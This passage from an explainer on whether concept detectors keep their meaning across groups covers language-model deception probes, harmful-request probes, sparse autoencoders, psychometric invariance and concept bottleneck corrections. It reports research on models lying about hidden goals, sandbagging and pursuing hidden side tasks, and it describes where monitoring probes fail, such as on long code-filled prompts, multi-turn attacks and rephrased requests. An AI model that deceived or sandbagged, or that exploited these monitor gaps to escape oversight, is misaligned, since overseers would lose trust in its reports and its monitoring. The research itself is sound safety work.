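High fidelity doesn't establish invariance. A detector that outputs "wings" whenever it recognizes a bird is consistent across photographs and drawings, but it does so even for a drawing of a bird's head, where no wings are visible. A proper test would need concept labels for both drawings and photographs, and for some concepts people would first have to agree on what the label means. A pencil sketch of a yellow warbler contains no yellow, for example, so they would have to decide whether "yellow crown" describes the picture or the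 bird it depicts.

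## Do concept detectors inside language models keep their meaning on new kinds of text?

Concept detectors often don't keep their meaning on new kinds of text. Detectors for lies or harmful requests can be nearly perfect on text that resembles their training data, then miss most cases when the scenario, phrasing or length changes. The detector may no longer separate text that contains the concept from text that doesn't, or its threshold may be in the wrong place. Detectors trained on very varied text have done much better, and AI companies now use some readings of models' internal activity in their monitoring systems.

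### How a linear probe gets its score

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a list of activations for every token. A linear probe turns one such list into a concept score:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, from one token or averaged over several, w is a direction and b is a constant. To build a probe for "this statement is false", researchers run true and false statements through the model, then use logistic regression to find the w and b that best separate the two groups. Kim and colleagues' concept activation vectors for images work much the same way.

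Let m₀ be the average activations of texts without the concept, and m₁ the average for texts with it. Then

intercept = w · m₀ + b

loading = w · (m₁ − m₀)

Suppose moving from news articles to chat messages adds the same vector d to the activations of every text. Then only the intercept changes, by w · d, and a new threshold is enough, as with a uniform shift from a new camera. If lies differ from honest statements in another direction in chat messages than they do in news, the loading changes. If the new difference is at a right angle to w, the loading falls to zero however large that difference is, and the old probe fails, although a new one trained on chat messages would work.

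### Lies in new scenarios

This seems to happen with probes for deception. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct either deceived someone or didn't, then tested it on three new scenarios. The probe's AUC was 0.874 when the model had to confirm its account of an insider trade, 0.706 for its written report on such a trade, and 0.606 for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Probes trained on the new scenarios reached 0.87 to 0.95.

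Those higher numbers don't prove that the model represents deception in a general way, because a probe trained on insider-trading reports can pick up cues that only occur in such reports. Better evidence comes from another of their experiments, which split the role-play activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and searched for a small set that made the probe transfer. With 8 to 15 components, a probe whose weights were still fitted only to role-play reached about 0.93 on the reports and 0.83 on sandbagging. The search used labeled examples from the new scenarios, so it can't be used for an unknown scenario. But the result suggests that lies in different settings have something in common, and that an ordinary probe relies too much on other things. When a language model picked the components from descriptions of what they seemed to represent,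 without examples from the new scenarios, the AUC rose to 0.881 for the reports but only 0.662 for sandbagging.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a common kind of deception probe on ten data sets. Its training data came from the language model Gemma 2 9B, which received the same factual statements with instructions to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. The probe's average AUC was 0.689. It reached 0.984 on a game in which the model had been told to lie, but only 0.374 on questions that pressured the model to lie about facts.

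An AUC below 0.5 means that honest answers usually scored higher than lies. The loading was therefore probably negative, which changing the threshold can't fix. Training with an instruction about lying under pressure raised the AUC on those questions to 0.697. Across 2,000 probes, the instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained 2.7 percent. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception isn't uniform, and that organizations should choose probes for the kinds of deception they are worried about. In psychometric terms, this would be a failure of configural invariance, because one name covers several constructs. Choosing the best probe for each data set after seeing the results gave an average AUC of 0.797, while a single probe chosen beforehand averaged 0.721.

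A probe with a high AUC can still miss many lies at a usable threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a falsification probe on the activations of one language model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it read records of tasks carried out by another, Gemini. The probe had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8 percent of the records with falsification at a threshold that flagged 2 percent of neutral turns, and 18.9 percent at a threshold that flagged 1 percent. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a probe with this AUC would catch about 79 and 71 percent at those thresholds. The comparison is rough, because false alarms are counted per turn and detections per record, but it suggests that a few neutral turns score as high as clear cases of falsification. So few turns barely change the AUC, but they will make up most of what someone sees if they can check only 1 percent of the turns.

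### What more varied training achieves

The best results so far come from a much larger training set. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and restricted the concept to "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false. Something earlier in the transcript usually shows that the statement is false, so the label doesn't depend on guessing what the model believes.

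They tested their probes on AI agents that carried out an ordinary computer task and, in some runs, also a hidden side task. These scenarios are very different from the training transcripts, most of which are simple conversations with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The probes detected the steps that served the side task with an AUC of 0.987 in one collection of tasks and 0.980 in another. The strongest language models that monitored the agents' visible actions reached 0.977 and 0.976. The probes' performance also improved as the training set grew.

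Part of the success may come from how they compute the score. After each step, they add a question about whether the agent did anything the user hadn't asked for. They run the probe separately on the answers "No." and "Yes." and subtract one score from the other. This corrects the intercept for each text, much as Hausladen and colleagues' subtraction of a neutral prompt did for each face. The long runs in the second collection still produced false alarms until the question asked specifically about "a hidden side task", a wording that requires knowing what to look for.

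Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared two models that both denied having a hidden goal. One had been trained to have that goal and was lying, and the other was telling the truth. The transcripts had the same structure, so the wording did not reveal which model was lying, but a probe separated them with an AUC of 0.995. It caught 94 percent of the lies with 3 percent false alarms. The threshold came from "in-distribution" data, which presumably means text like the training set, so the intercept seems to have carried over as well.

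With one lying model and one honest model, though, any constant difference between their activations could be mistaken for a difference between lies and truth. Comparing a model's true hidden goal with goals it doesn't have avoids this problem, and the AUC in that comparison was as high as 0.997.

### Harmful requests in a different style

Probes for harmful requests can fail on new datasets when the training data offer a shortcut. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless requests all came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes correctly classified at least 98.8 percent of new requests from the same collections. On HarmBench, which contains only harmful requests, they recognized between 0 and 30.5 percent as harmful.

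Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed boundary and no AUC, so their accuracy figures alone can't show whether only the threshold shifted. They also tested harmless requests from another collection, Dolly. For six of the seven models, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a smaller share of HarmBench's harmful requests than of Dolly's harmless ones. With Llama-3.1-70B, for example, it flagged 0.5 percent of the harmful requests and 5.4 percent of the harmless ones. A threshold shift that is the same for both collections can't cause this reversal. A likely explanation is that the probe had learned to tell questions from instructions. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of instructions, while many of HarmBench's harmful requests are phrased as instructions.

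To test whether phrasing affected the probes, Wang and colleagues had a language model replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63 to 92 percent of these harmless requests as harmful. When the language model rephrased the harmless requests from two of the collections, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100 percent of them as harmless.

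The probes also flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The models may still represent harm, because probes trained on one harmless and one harmful collection could learn to separate the two without detecting harm itself.

### Very long inputs

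In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They included harmless cybersecurity questions in the training data so that the probes would not rely on vocabulary. They trained most of the probes on short texts, because training on long ones took 22 times the resources, and also set the thresholds on short texts. They then tested the probes on prompts filled with computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

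The probes differ mainly in how they combine the tokens. An attention probe computes a weighted average and learns which tokens deserve more weight.

| How the probe combines tokens | Attacks missed (short, long) | Harmless prompts flagged (short, long) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7%, 99.1% | 1.1%, 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0%, 87.9% | 0.3%, 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 9.5%, 0.0% | 1.1%, 82.1% |
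| Highest average over ten neighboring tokens | 8.6%, 3.0% | 0.7%, 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4%, 1.3% | 0.6%, 1.2% |

A plain average dilutes the attack. If the request takes up 200 of 900,000 tokens, it supplies only one in 4,500 of the numbers being averaged, so the loading falls almost to zero. Taking the highest score avoids this but raises the intercept, because a longer text has more chances to contain a token that scores high by accident. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt of 200 tokens has a 0.02 percent chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59 percent chance.

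Averaging over ten neighboring tokens and taking the highest average is a compromise that works well here. A separate threshold for long prompts might also help, since prompt length is easy to measure. Kramár and colleagues report error rates but no AUC for these probes, so it isn't clear how much a new threshold would help.

The ten-token probe also missed 26 percent of attacks that developed over several turns of a conversation, even though its training data included such conversations. These attacks begin harmlessly and may be harder to recognize. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the same inputs, also missed a higher share of these attacks (13.5 percent) than of the short ones (8.6 percent).

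### Features that get their names afterwards

With a probe, researchers choose the concept first and then look for a direction. A sparse autoencoder, which *ConceptScope* used to sort images, first learns features from which it can reconstruct the model's activations on unlabeled text. Each feature is computed much like a probe's score, w · h + b, but is set to zero below a cutoff. A language model then writes a short description of each feature from the texts that activate it most strongly. The description is a guess about what the feature measures, and the training does not ensure that it is correct.

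Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested sparse autoencoder features on 113 classification tasks with Gemma 2 9B. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", detected whether a sentence contained the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. They then translated the phrase itself into 15 languages, and the feature responded most strongly to the English phrase and not at all to the French one. Whether this is a failure depends on how the feature is labeled, because it is an excellent detector of the English phrase but a poor detector of living rooms in general.

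Other descriptions were wrong even in English. One feature recognized places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another distinguished ChatGPT text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. In that data set, the ChatGPT samples more often ended in a period and the human ones in a space. Even removing the last character of each sample could make this detector useless.

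Kantamneni and colleagues also built probes from several features and tested them on eight data sets with shifted text, such as translations or altered names. These probes often did worse than ordinary linear probes. Removing features with irrelevant descriptions raised the AUC for the French sentences by only 0.024, which suggests that the relevant features were the main problem.

### Do concepts have the same structure in models and people?

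The two groups can also be people and a language model. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, tested whether psychological traits relate to one another in the same way in a model as in people. This condition is related to configural invariance but weaker.

Hsu and colleagues used questionnaires that measure 16 traits, such as loneliness and satisfaction with life. For each trait, they gave a model sets of answers with the highest possible values on the questions about that trait and random values on the rest. They did the same with the lowest possible values, and used the difference between the average activations as the direction for the trait. If lonely people tend to be less satisfied with life, the directions for loneliness and life satisfaction should point roughly opposite ways. They compared the cosine similarities of all 120 pairs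 of directions with the correlations between the same traits among 272 Taiwanese university students.

The match was closest for the instruction-trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, with a correlation of 0.66. The 7-billion-parameter version reached 0.42, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model reached 0.37. For the seven models without instruction training, the correlation was at most 0.14. Even in the best case, the human correlations account for less than half of the variation in the model's similarities. The students are also a narrow sample, and another population might show a somewhat different pattern of correlations.

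Texts about related traits use similar words, and that alone could produce a match. Hsu and colleagues controlled for how similar the questions are in meaning, and the match hardly changed.

The same explanation held up better in mathematics. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, computed directions for 201 mathematical concepts from texts about them. The directions reflected how closely two concepts are related but not which one includes the other, for example that every field is a ring but not every ring is a field. Simple word statistics from the same texts captured the closeness at least as well, and once Gangloff removed what these statistics explained, the directions no longer reflected it. A probe on the model's activations could tell whether an object belonged to a given structure, so the model did contain the missing information.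 Cosine similarities and correlations are the same whichever concept comes first, so a comparison like the one with the students can't detect this kind of difference between a model and people.

### How companies use these readings

Probes are attractive as monitors because they reuse activations that the language model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that checks the same inputs. Their work informed probes that Google now uses in Gemini to detect cyberattack requests. They recommend using the probe to classify clear cases and sending uncertain ones to a language model. Sending about 8 percent of inputs to the language model gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the uncertainty in this comparison was large.

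A cascade helps with a new kind of text only if the probe's scores fall in the uncertain range. If the text lowers every score, as long prompts may have done with the attention probe, attacks can score as clearly harmless and never reach the language model. Checking a random sample of the cases outside the uncertain range would reveal such a shift.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2026) describes a tool that produces a sentence instead of a detector score. One language model turns an activation into a description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from it. Anthropic used the tool to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model represented the situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The training rewards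 accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions. An invariance test could still compare, for each kind of text, how often the descriptions mention a concept when it is present and when it is absent.

Such tools are increasingly needed because, as Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*, newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic already runs production monitors that build on translating activations into text, but Lindsey's team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

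## If two cases get the same concept score, can a reviewer treat them alike?

A reviewer can't always treat them alike. Even when a detector passes every test of measurement invariance, a concept can be very likely in one group and only 50% likely in another at the same score, because the concept is more common in the first group. The problem shrinks as the detector becomes more accurate. A reviewer can also correct for it by taking the group into account, but with groups of people this can mean treating two people with the same score differently.

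Invariance tests start from the true level of the concept and look at the scores. A reviewer sees the score and has to infer the concept. Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of knee X-rays that show bone spurs and 10 percent of those that don't, both at a specialist clinic and in a public screening program. The yes-or-no flag is invariant, since its hit and false alarm rates are the same in both places. But half of the clinic's patients have spurs, compared with a tenth of the people in the screening program. These are the results for 1,000 X-rays from each place:

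| | Specialist clinic | Screening program |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays with bone spurs | 500 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 450 | 90 |
| False alarms | 50 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 50% |
| Share of unflagged X-rays that show spurs | 10% | 1.2% |

A radiologist can usually rely on a flag from the clinic, but half the flags from the screening program are wrong. A general rule explains why:

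odds of the concept given the score = odds of the concept in the group × (how common the score is with the concept / how common it is without)

The detector is nine times as likely to flag a case with spurs as one without. Measurement invariance makes this ratio the same at the clinic and in the screening program. A flag therefore raises the odds of spurs from 1:1 to 9:1 at the clinic, but from 1:9 to 1:1 in the screening program. Unless the detector is perfect, the odds after a flag can match only if spurs are equally common in both places. If it flagged 99 percent of cases with spurs and 1 percent of cases without them, a flag would be right 99 percent of the time at the clinic and 92 percent in the screening program.

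Borderline scores are the hardest to interpret without knowing the group. The "yellow crown" detector from the spring and autumn example averages 0.20 without a yellow crown and 0.26 with one, and its errors have a standard deviation of 0.02. A score of 0.23 is equally likely with or without a yellow crown, so the reviewer can only go by how common yellow crowns are in the group. The chance that the bird has one is 50 percent in a group where half the birds do and 10 percent where a tenth do. At a score of 0.26, the chances are 99 and 91 percent.

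### When the concept is a matter of degree

Many concepts come in degrees, such as the size of a bone spur. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, defines person comparison invariance as the condition that people with the same score S have the same expected level of the construct ξ, whatever their group G:

E(ξ | S, G) = E(ξ | S)

He then works out how far two groups can depart from this when scalar invariance holds. His formula applies to sums of answers, and one can treat a single detector's score as a sum with one term. It uses three quantities:

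- C is the score converted to the construct's scale, by subtracting the sum of the intercepts and dividing by the sum of the loadings. Without measurement error, C would equal the true level.
- ω (omega) is the reliability of the score, the share of its variance within a group that comes from the construct.
- κ (kappa) is the group's average level of the construct.

Within a group, the line that predicts the construct from C has a slope of ω. It passes through the group's average, which is κ for both the construct and C, so

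expected construct = κ + ω(C − κ) = κ(1 − ω) + ωC

A high C is probably partly due to luck, so the best estimate of the true value lies between C and the group's average, κ. The estimate equals C if the score is perfectly reliable and κ if the score is pure noise.

Now take a reference group R, whose average is set to 0, and a second group F. For two people with the same score, subtracting R's estimate from F's gives

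difference = κF(1 − ωF) + (ωF − ωR)C

The first term comes from the difference in averages and is the same at every score. The second comes from the difference in reliability and grows as scores become more extreme.

Sočan applies this to a resilience questionnaire with ten questions and totals from 0 to 40. Scalar invariance held well between people with more and less education. The more educated group averaged 0.342 standard deviations higher, and the reliability was 0.788 in that group and 0.840 in the other. The difference is therefore 0.342 × 0.212 − 0.052 × C:

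| C | Expected resilience, less education | Expected resilience, more education | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.84 | −0.72 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| 1.4 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.65 | −0.03 |

The two lines cross at a total of 32.8. Sočan tentatively calls differences below 0.2 standard deviations negligible, and the lines differ by more than that only at totals of 12 or less.

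So neither scalar nor strict invariance is enough for comparing individuals, because the groups can still differ in their averages. They can also differ in reliability, even when the detector's error variance is the same in both. If the error variance on the construct's scale is 0.25, reliability is 0.80 in a group where the construct has a variance of 1, but 0.67 where it has a variance of 0.5. If an earlier step has removed the clear cases, the cases that reach the reviewer vary less on the construct, so the score is less reliable for them than for the full data.

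Sočan finds the effects small for reliable questionnaires, but some concept detectors are far less reliable. After the CHILI repair, CLIP's scores for object parts had an AUC of about 0.60 within a class on ImageNet. If the scores for images with and without the part follow bell curves of equal width, and half the images show the part, the reliability is about 0.03. The best estimate for any image is then nearly its class average, whatever its score.

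To test person comparison invariance, Sočan suggests first establishing scalar invariance, then testing whether the groups have equal reliabilities and equal averages. If human labels are available, a more direct test is to compare how often the concept is present in each group among cases with similar scores.

### Why equal measurement and equal prediction conflict

Psychologists use a related condition called predictive invariance, which holds if people with the same test score have the same distribution of outcomes, such as college grades, in every group. Person comparison invariance is the special case in which the predicted outcome is the construct itself. The psychometrician Roger Millsap showed in 1997 that predictive invariance is usually evidence of measurement bias, though many psychologists had taken it as evidence that a test was unbiased. *The Attack of the Psychometricians*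 (Borsboom, 2006) summarizes his result as showing that if two groups differ in their average on the construct, a test with predictive invariance must have measurement bias. A test without measurement bias will generally give different prediction equations for the two groups.

*A Study of Statistical Power and Type I Errors in Testing* (Olivera Aguilar, 2010), a thesis that Millsap supervised, sets out the narrow exceptions for a single construct and straight-line predictions. Strict invariance and equal prediction slopes can hold together only if the construct has the same variance in both groups. Even then, the group with the higher average on the construct has the higher prediction intercept, according to two theorems from Millsap's *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998). Both kinds of invariance can therefore hold together only if the groups have the same average and variance,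 except in special cases such as a test without error.

*Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) points out that one can therefore give a test predictive invariance by adding questions that are biased against the lower-scoring group. Something similar may happen when a network learns a concept from labels. Yellow crowns are very rare among blue jays, so a detector that lowers the "yellow crown" score of every blue jay will be right more often on ordinary photographs. A score of 0.9 might then mean a 90 percent chance of a yellow crown for any species. But the detector would miss the crown on the rare blue jay that has one, which is how the detectors failed on the swapped birds. Making the score describe only the crown may make predictions less accurate.

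College admission tests show how far the two conditions can diverge. In *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019) tested both on data from 176 American colleges. Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower on the SAT mathematics test than White students with the same underlying ability. Yet earlier studies had found that admission tests predict higher college grades for ethnic minorities than they actually earn, which could easily look like a bias in their favor. Nearly a quarter of the significant differences in prediction intercepts were no longer significant once the analysis allowed for measurement error. Some of these may have disappeared because the method gives less precise estimates, but others probably came from unreliable scores.

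Equally accurate labels in two groups are poor evidence that a concept bottleneck model's concepts mean the same thing in both. Millsap and Meredith (1992) concluded more broadly in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias* that studies relying only on observed measures can't, in general, establish whether a measurement is biased.

### Errors at a cutoff

A hospital might send every patient whose spur score exceeds a cutoff to a radiologist. Borsboom and colleagues show that an invariant score can still produce more errors in one group than in another. In their example, everyone is truly above the cutoff, so every error is a missed person. The score misses 16 percent of people who are one unit above the cutoff and 2 percent of those who are two units above it, whatever their group. In the first group, 80 percent of people are one unit above and 20 percent are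 two units above, while the second group has the reverse. The score therefore misses 13 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second, because more people in the first group are close to the cutoff.

They also simulated groups whose averages differ by one standard deviation, selecting the top 5 or 25 percent of everyone. With an invariant test, the groups' hit rates differed by 5 to 10 percentage points, and the share of selected people who truly belonged above the cutoff differed by up to 20 points when the test was less reliable. Both rates were lower in the group with the lower average, which also had fewer false alarms among people who belonged below the cutoff.

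As with the chest X-rays, when a concept comes in degrees, comparing hit rates on a yes-or-no label is not a safe test of whether a detector measures the same thing across groups.

### How a shift passes through the head

A linear head passes on a detector's errors in a simple way. If the detector scores a concept δ too high for everyone in one group, each label score changes by

weight × δ

In the earlier example with two species, "yellow crown" had a weight of 2.0 for species A and −1.0 for species B. If a camera raises the "yellow crown" score by 0.1, A's total rises by 0.2 and B's falls by 0.1, so every photograph from this camera shifts 0.3 toward A. The label changes only where B was ahead by less than 0.3. A reviewer who checks a few clear cases may see no label change, although the shift is present in all of them.

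Shifts in several concept scores can add up. Suppose all 112 concepts in a bird model shift by 0.02 and have weights of 1 or −1 for some species. If each shift is equally likely to raise or lower the species' label score, the total change is typically about 0.2, but if they all change it in the same direction, the total is 2.2. A new camera can shift many scores in related ways, so it would be unwise to count on the shifts canceling out.

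A difference in loadings has a less uniform effect because it changes the label score in proportion to how much of the concept a case has. It is also hard to detect from predictions. *Adjusting Group Intercept and Slope Bias in Predictive Equations* cites a finding by Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce that, under common conditions, standard tests had less than a 10 percent chance of detecting a difference in slopes even with 400 people.

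The head can also make errors when δ is zero. If it is trained on noisy concept scores without group information, it will tend to predict too high a label score in groups where a concept that raises the label score is rarer. This happens because the head can't pull scores toward each group's average, as Sočan's formula does, without that information.

### Correcting for the group

Engineers can use group membership to correct concept scores, for example by subtracting a camera's constant error. They could get the same labels by changing the head's constants for that camera, but the reviewer would still see the wrong concept score. Before making a correction, it is worth calculating how many decisions it would change. *Understanding the Impact of Partial Factorial Invariance on Selection Accuracy* (2017) provides a program that does this for tests in which some questions are not invariant.

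A detector can also use group membership as evidence about the concept. It could report a 50 percent chance of spurs for a flag from the screening program and 90 percent for one from the clinic. These probabilities are accurate for both reviewers only while the share of patients with spurs in each group stays the same. If the share in the screening program rises from 10 to 20 percent, a flag there is right 69 percent of the time, but the detector still reports 50 percent.

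Building the group's base rate into the score can also lead a reviewer to count it twice. A radiologist who knows that spurs are rare in the screening program may see "50 percent" and discount it further. If she applies the odds of 1 to 9 again, she will arrive at 10 percent. It seems better to show her an invariant score and the local base rate side by side, so she can see what each contributes.

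Another option is a separate threshold for each group. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Robert Thorndike argued for this in 1971 because he wanted the number of people selected from each group to be proportional to the number who would succeed. But separate thresholds can't equalize everything. In the spur example, suppose the scores follow bell curves of equal width. If the screening program raised its threshold until 90 percent of its flags were right, the two radiologists could trust a flag equally, but the program would flag only about 53 percent of the people with spurs, down from 90 percent.

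Reporting uncertainty helps a reviewer judge how much a group difference matters. In the resilience data, the true level of a less educated person with a given score varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 0.4. The group difference of 0.12 at C = −1 is less than a third of that, so it is weak evidence of which of two people is more resilient, though it still matters over thousands of decisions. The uncertainty also has to be estimated for the right group, since an error range estimated at one hospital won't include an unknown shift at another.

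Averaging several detectors for each concept makes the score more reliable without using group membership. Suppose one detector has a reliability of 0.5 and two groups differ by 0.5 standard deviations on the concept. Cases from the two groups with the same score then differ by 0.25 standard deviations on average. Averaging four equally good detectors with unrelated errors raises the reliability to 0.8 and reduces the difference to 0.10. If half of the error variance is common to all four, as it might be for prompts that share an encoder, the reliability is only 0.62 and the difference is 0.19. If all the detectors score one group too high by the same amount, averaging doesn't reduce that shift.

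### The case against using group membership

The objections apply more to groups of people than to groups of cameras. Borsboom and colleagues quote the statistician Howard Wainer, who distinguishes tests used as measurements from tests used as contests. A doctor diagnosing a patient should use everything that improves the estimate, including the patient's group. But if two applicants get the same score on a selection test, it isn't proper to prefer one because of their mother's education. Borsboom and colleagues tend to agree, and add that using different cutoffs for different groups may be illegal.

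A radiologist who uses a spur score to choose a treatment is using it as a measurement. If the hospital has too few surgery appointments and ranks patients by severity, the same score becomes part of a contest for those appointments.

There are also practical objections to using group base rates. Everyone belongs to many groups, and each can have a different base rate. Spurs may be rare in the screening program but common among its patients over 80, and the statistics don't determine which group to use. Narrower groups describe a person better but have fewer labeled cases. The labels used to estimate the base rates may also be biased against a group.

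Ignoring the group also has a drawback. Borsboom and colleagues warn that if more of the people wrongly accepted come from a minority group, others may notice and take it as support for their prejudice. Similarly, a radiologist who finds that half the flags from the screening program are wrong may stop taking any of them seriously, including the correct ones.

Their own proposal doesn't use group membership. Anyone who scores near the cutoff answers extra questions chosen to be most informative there, which reduces errors where most of them occur. For a concept detector, the equivalent would be to have a second, different detector or a person check every borderline case carefully. In the bird example, a reviewer who sees a score of 0.23 has only the base rate to go on, so a good look at the crown would help more than any adjustment for the group. These extra checks reduce the differences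 between groups but don't remove them, and they can't help with a case that a measurement shift has moved far from the cutoff.

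## Can a person correct a model's decision by correcting its concepts?

A person can correct a model's decision by correcting its concepts if the head was trained on true concept values and takes only concept values as input. Many accurate models don't meet that condition. In some of them, replacing wrong concept scores with the right ones makes the predicted labels less accurate. In others, the predicted label for a noisy image stays wrong even after a person corrects every concept.

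In a concept intervention, the reviewer replaces a wrong score with a number that the head can use. If the scores run from 0 to 1, "present" becomes 1 and "absent" becomes 0. Raw scores have no natural end points, so Koh and colleagues suggested using the 95th percentile of the concept's scores in the training data for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent".

In the earlier two-species example, poor light lowered the "yellow crown" score to 0.3, and the label changed from A to B. If a reviewer sets the score to 1, A's label score becomes 1.1 and B's becomes −0.7, so the model predicts A again. The correction works because the reviewer can see the crown, the head uses the score as a measure of whether the crown is yellow, and nothing else about the photograph affects the label.

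The first condition fails if a leaf hides the bird's crown, or if the concept is "a loud, melodious song". The other two depend on how engineers built and trained the model, so a reviewer can't check them by looking at the picture.

The same conditions apply outside image recognition. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that some software now has a language model answer fixed questions, such as ones about an AI agent's next action, and then applies a rule to the answers. They classify this kind of software as a concept bottleneck model, with the questions as its concepts.

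### Scores that carry more than the concept

Leakage breaks the second condition. Suppose species X and Y both have yellow crowns, but the detector usually returns 0.95 for X and 0.85 for Y. Both scores correctly indicate a yellow crown, and joint training allows the head to exploit the difference:

lead of X over Y = 40 × (score − 0.90)

The lead is 2 for a typical X and −2 for a typical Y, so the model identifies both correctly. Suppose a reviewer looks at a bird of species Y, confirms that its crown is yellow and sets the score to 1. The lead rises to 4, and the model now wrongly predicts X, even though the reviewer was right about the crown.

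Mahinpei and colleagues described leakage in 2021, and Havasi and colleagues worked on remedies in 2022. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy from that period, a hard bottleneck, which rounds every score to "present" or "absent" before the head uses it. In the example, rounding removes the leak, but the model then needs another concept to tell X from Y.

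Accuracy doesn't reveal leakage, because leaked information helps predict the label. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", because the team helps it predict "male". Recent work therefore tries to measure leakage directly. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as

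I(concept score; label) > I(true concept; label)

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much information one quantity gives about another. If X and Y are equally common, the true crown color gives no information about whether a bird is X or Y, but the score gives almost one bit. Estimating these quantities from data is harder. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of their measure depended on the type of classifier they used to estimate it, and they tested it mainly on synthetic data.

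A low leakage value can also be misleading. Skirzyński and colleagues applied two leakage measures from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) to four model designs in a single run. An energy-based model had almost no leakage on either measure, although it predicts the label directly from the image until someone intervenes. Both measures cover only information in the concept scores, not information that reaches the prediction without passing through those scores.

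### When the right answer makes the label worse

Skirzyński and colleagues tested corrections on pictures of fictional robots called Glorps and Drents. They chose the rule that links body parts to robot type, so they knew every concept's true value. An ordinary network without concepts was 88 percent accurate. The table shows the accuracy of concept bottleneck models when every correction is right. The last three rows are for label-free models.

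| Source of the concepts | No corrections | Up to one concept per robot | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 84.5% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| What annotators would list from the training robots | 77.6% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| The same list, labeled by CLIP | 71.9% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| A language model's list | 72.7% | 66.6% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 71.1% | 68.4% |

(The last two columns include robots that received no correction, because the procedure only intervenes where a correction seems likely to change the label.)

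Supplying the true concept values improved the first two models and harmed the other three. To find out why, Skirzyński and colleagues repeated the interventions with each model's own answers, replacing scores above 0.5 with "present" and lower ones with "absent". This rounding keeps every answer the same and removes only the finer detail in the scores. For the concepts that CLIP labeled, rounding lowered accuracy on the affected robots by 11.3 points, while the true values lowered it by 14.7. For the language model's list, rounding and the true values each lowered it by 7.8 points.

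Skirzyński and colleagues conclude that these models depend on leakage, which any intervention removes. That seems to explain most of the loss, but the replacement values may add to it. In the label-free models, an intervention marks a concept as present by setting its score to the 95th percentile of the training scores, which is higher than the score of a typical image with the concept.

Corrections also made label-free models less accurate on real photographs. On 25 bird species from the CUB dataset, a label-free model's accuracy fell from 84.8 to 44.5 percent after a simulated reviewer corrected every concept, while that of a model trained on human concept labels rose from 39.6 to 70.6 percent. These figures come from a single run. Someone who chose between these two models by their accuracy before corrections would pick the one that corrections make worse. On skin images with seven clinical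 concepts, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of a model trained on clinicians' labels from 69.0 to 83.8 percent. The label-free model fell from 69.7 to 60.0 percent after up to two corrections and returned to 68.8 percent after all seven.

### Why designers add a side channel

In the table, the second model remains less accurate than the first even after every correction, because its list of concepts is incomplete. Four of the ten foot types never appeared in training, and 40 percent of the test robots had one of them. For these robots, every foot concept on the list is correctly marked "absent", so the head can't determine whether the feet are pointed or flat. With all concepts corrected, the model was right about 77 percent of these robots and 92 percent of the others.

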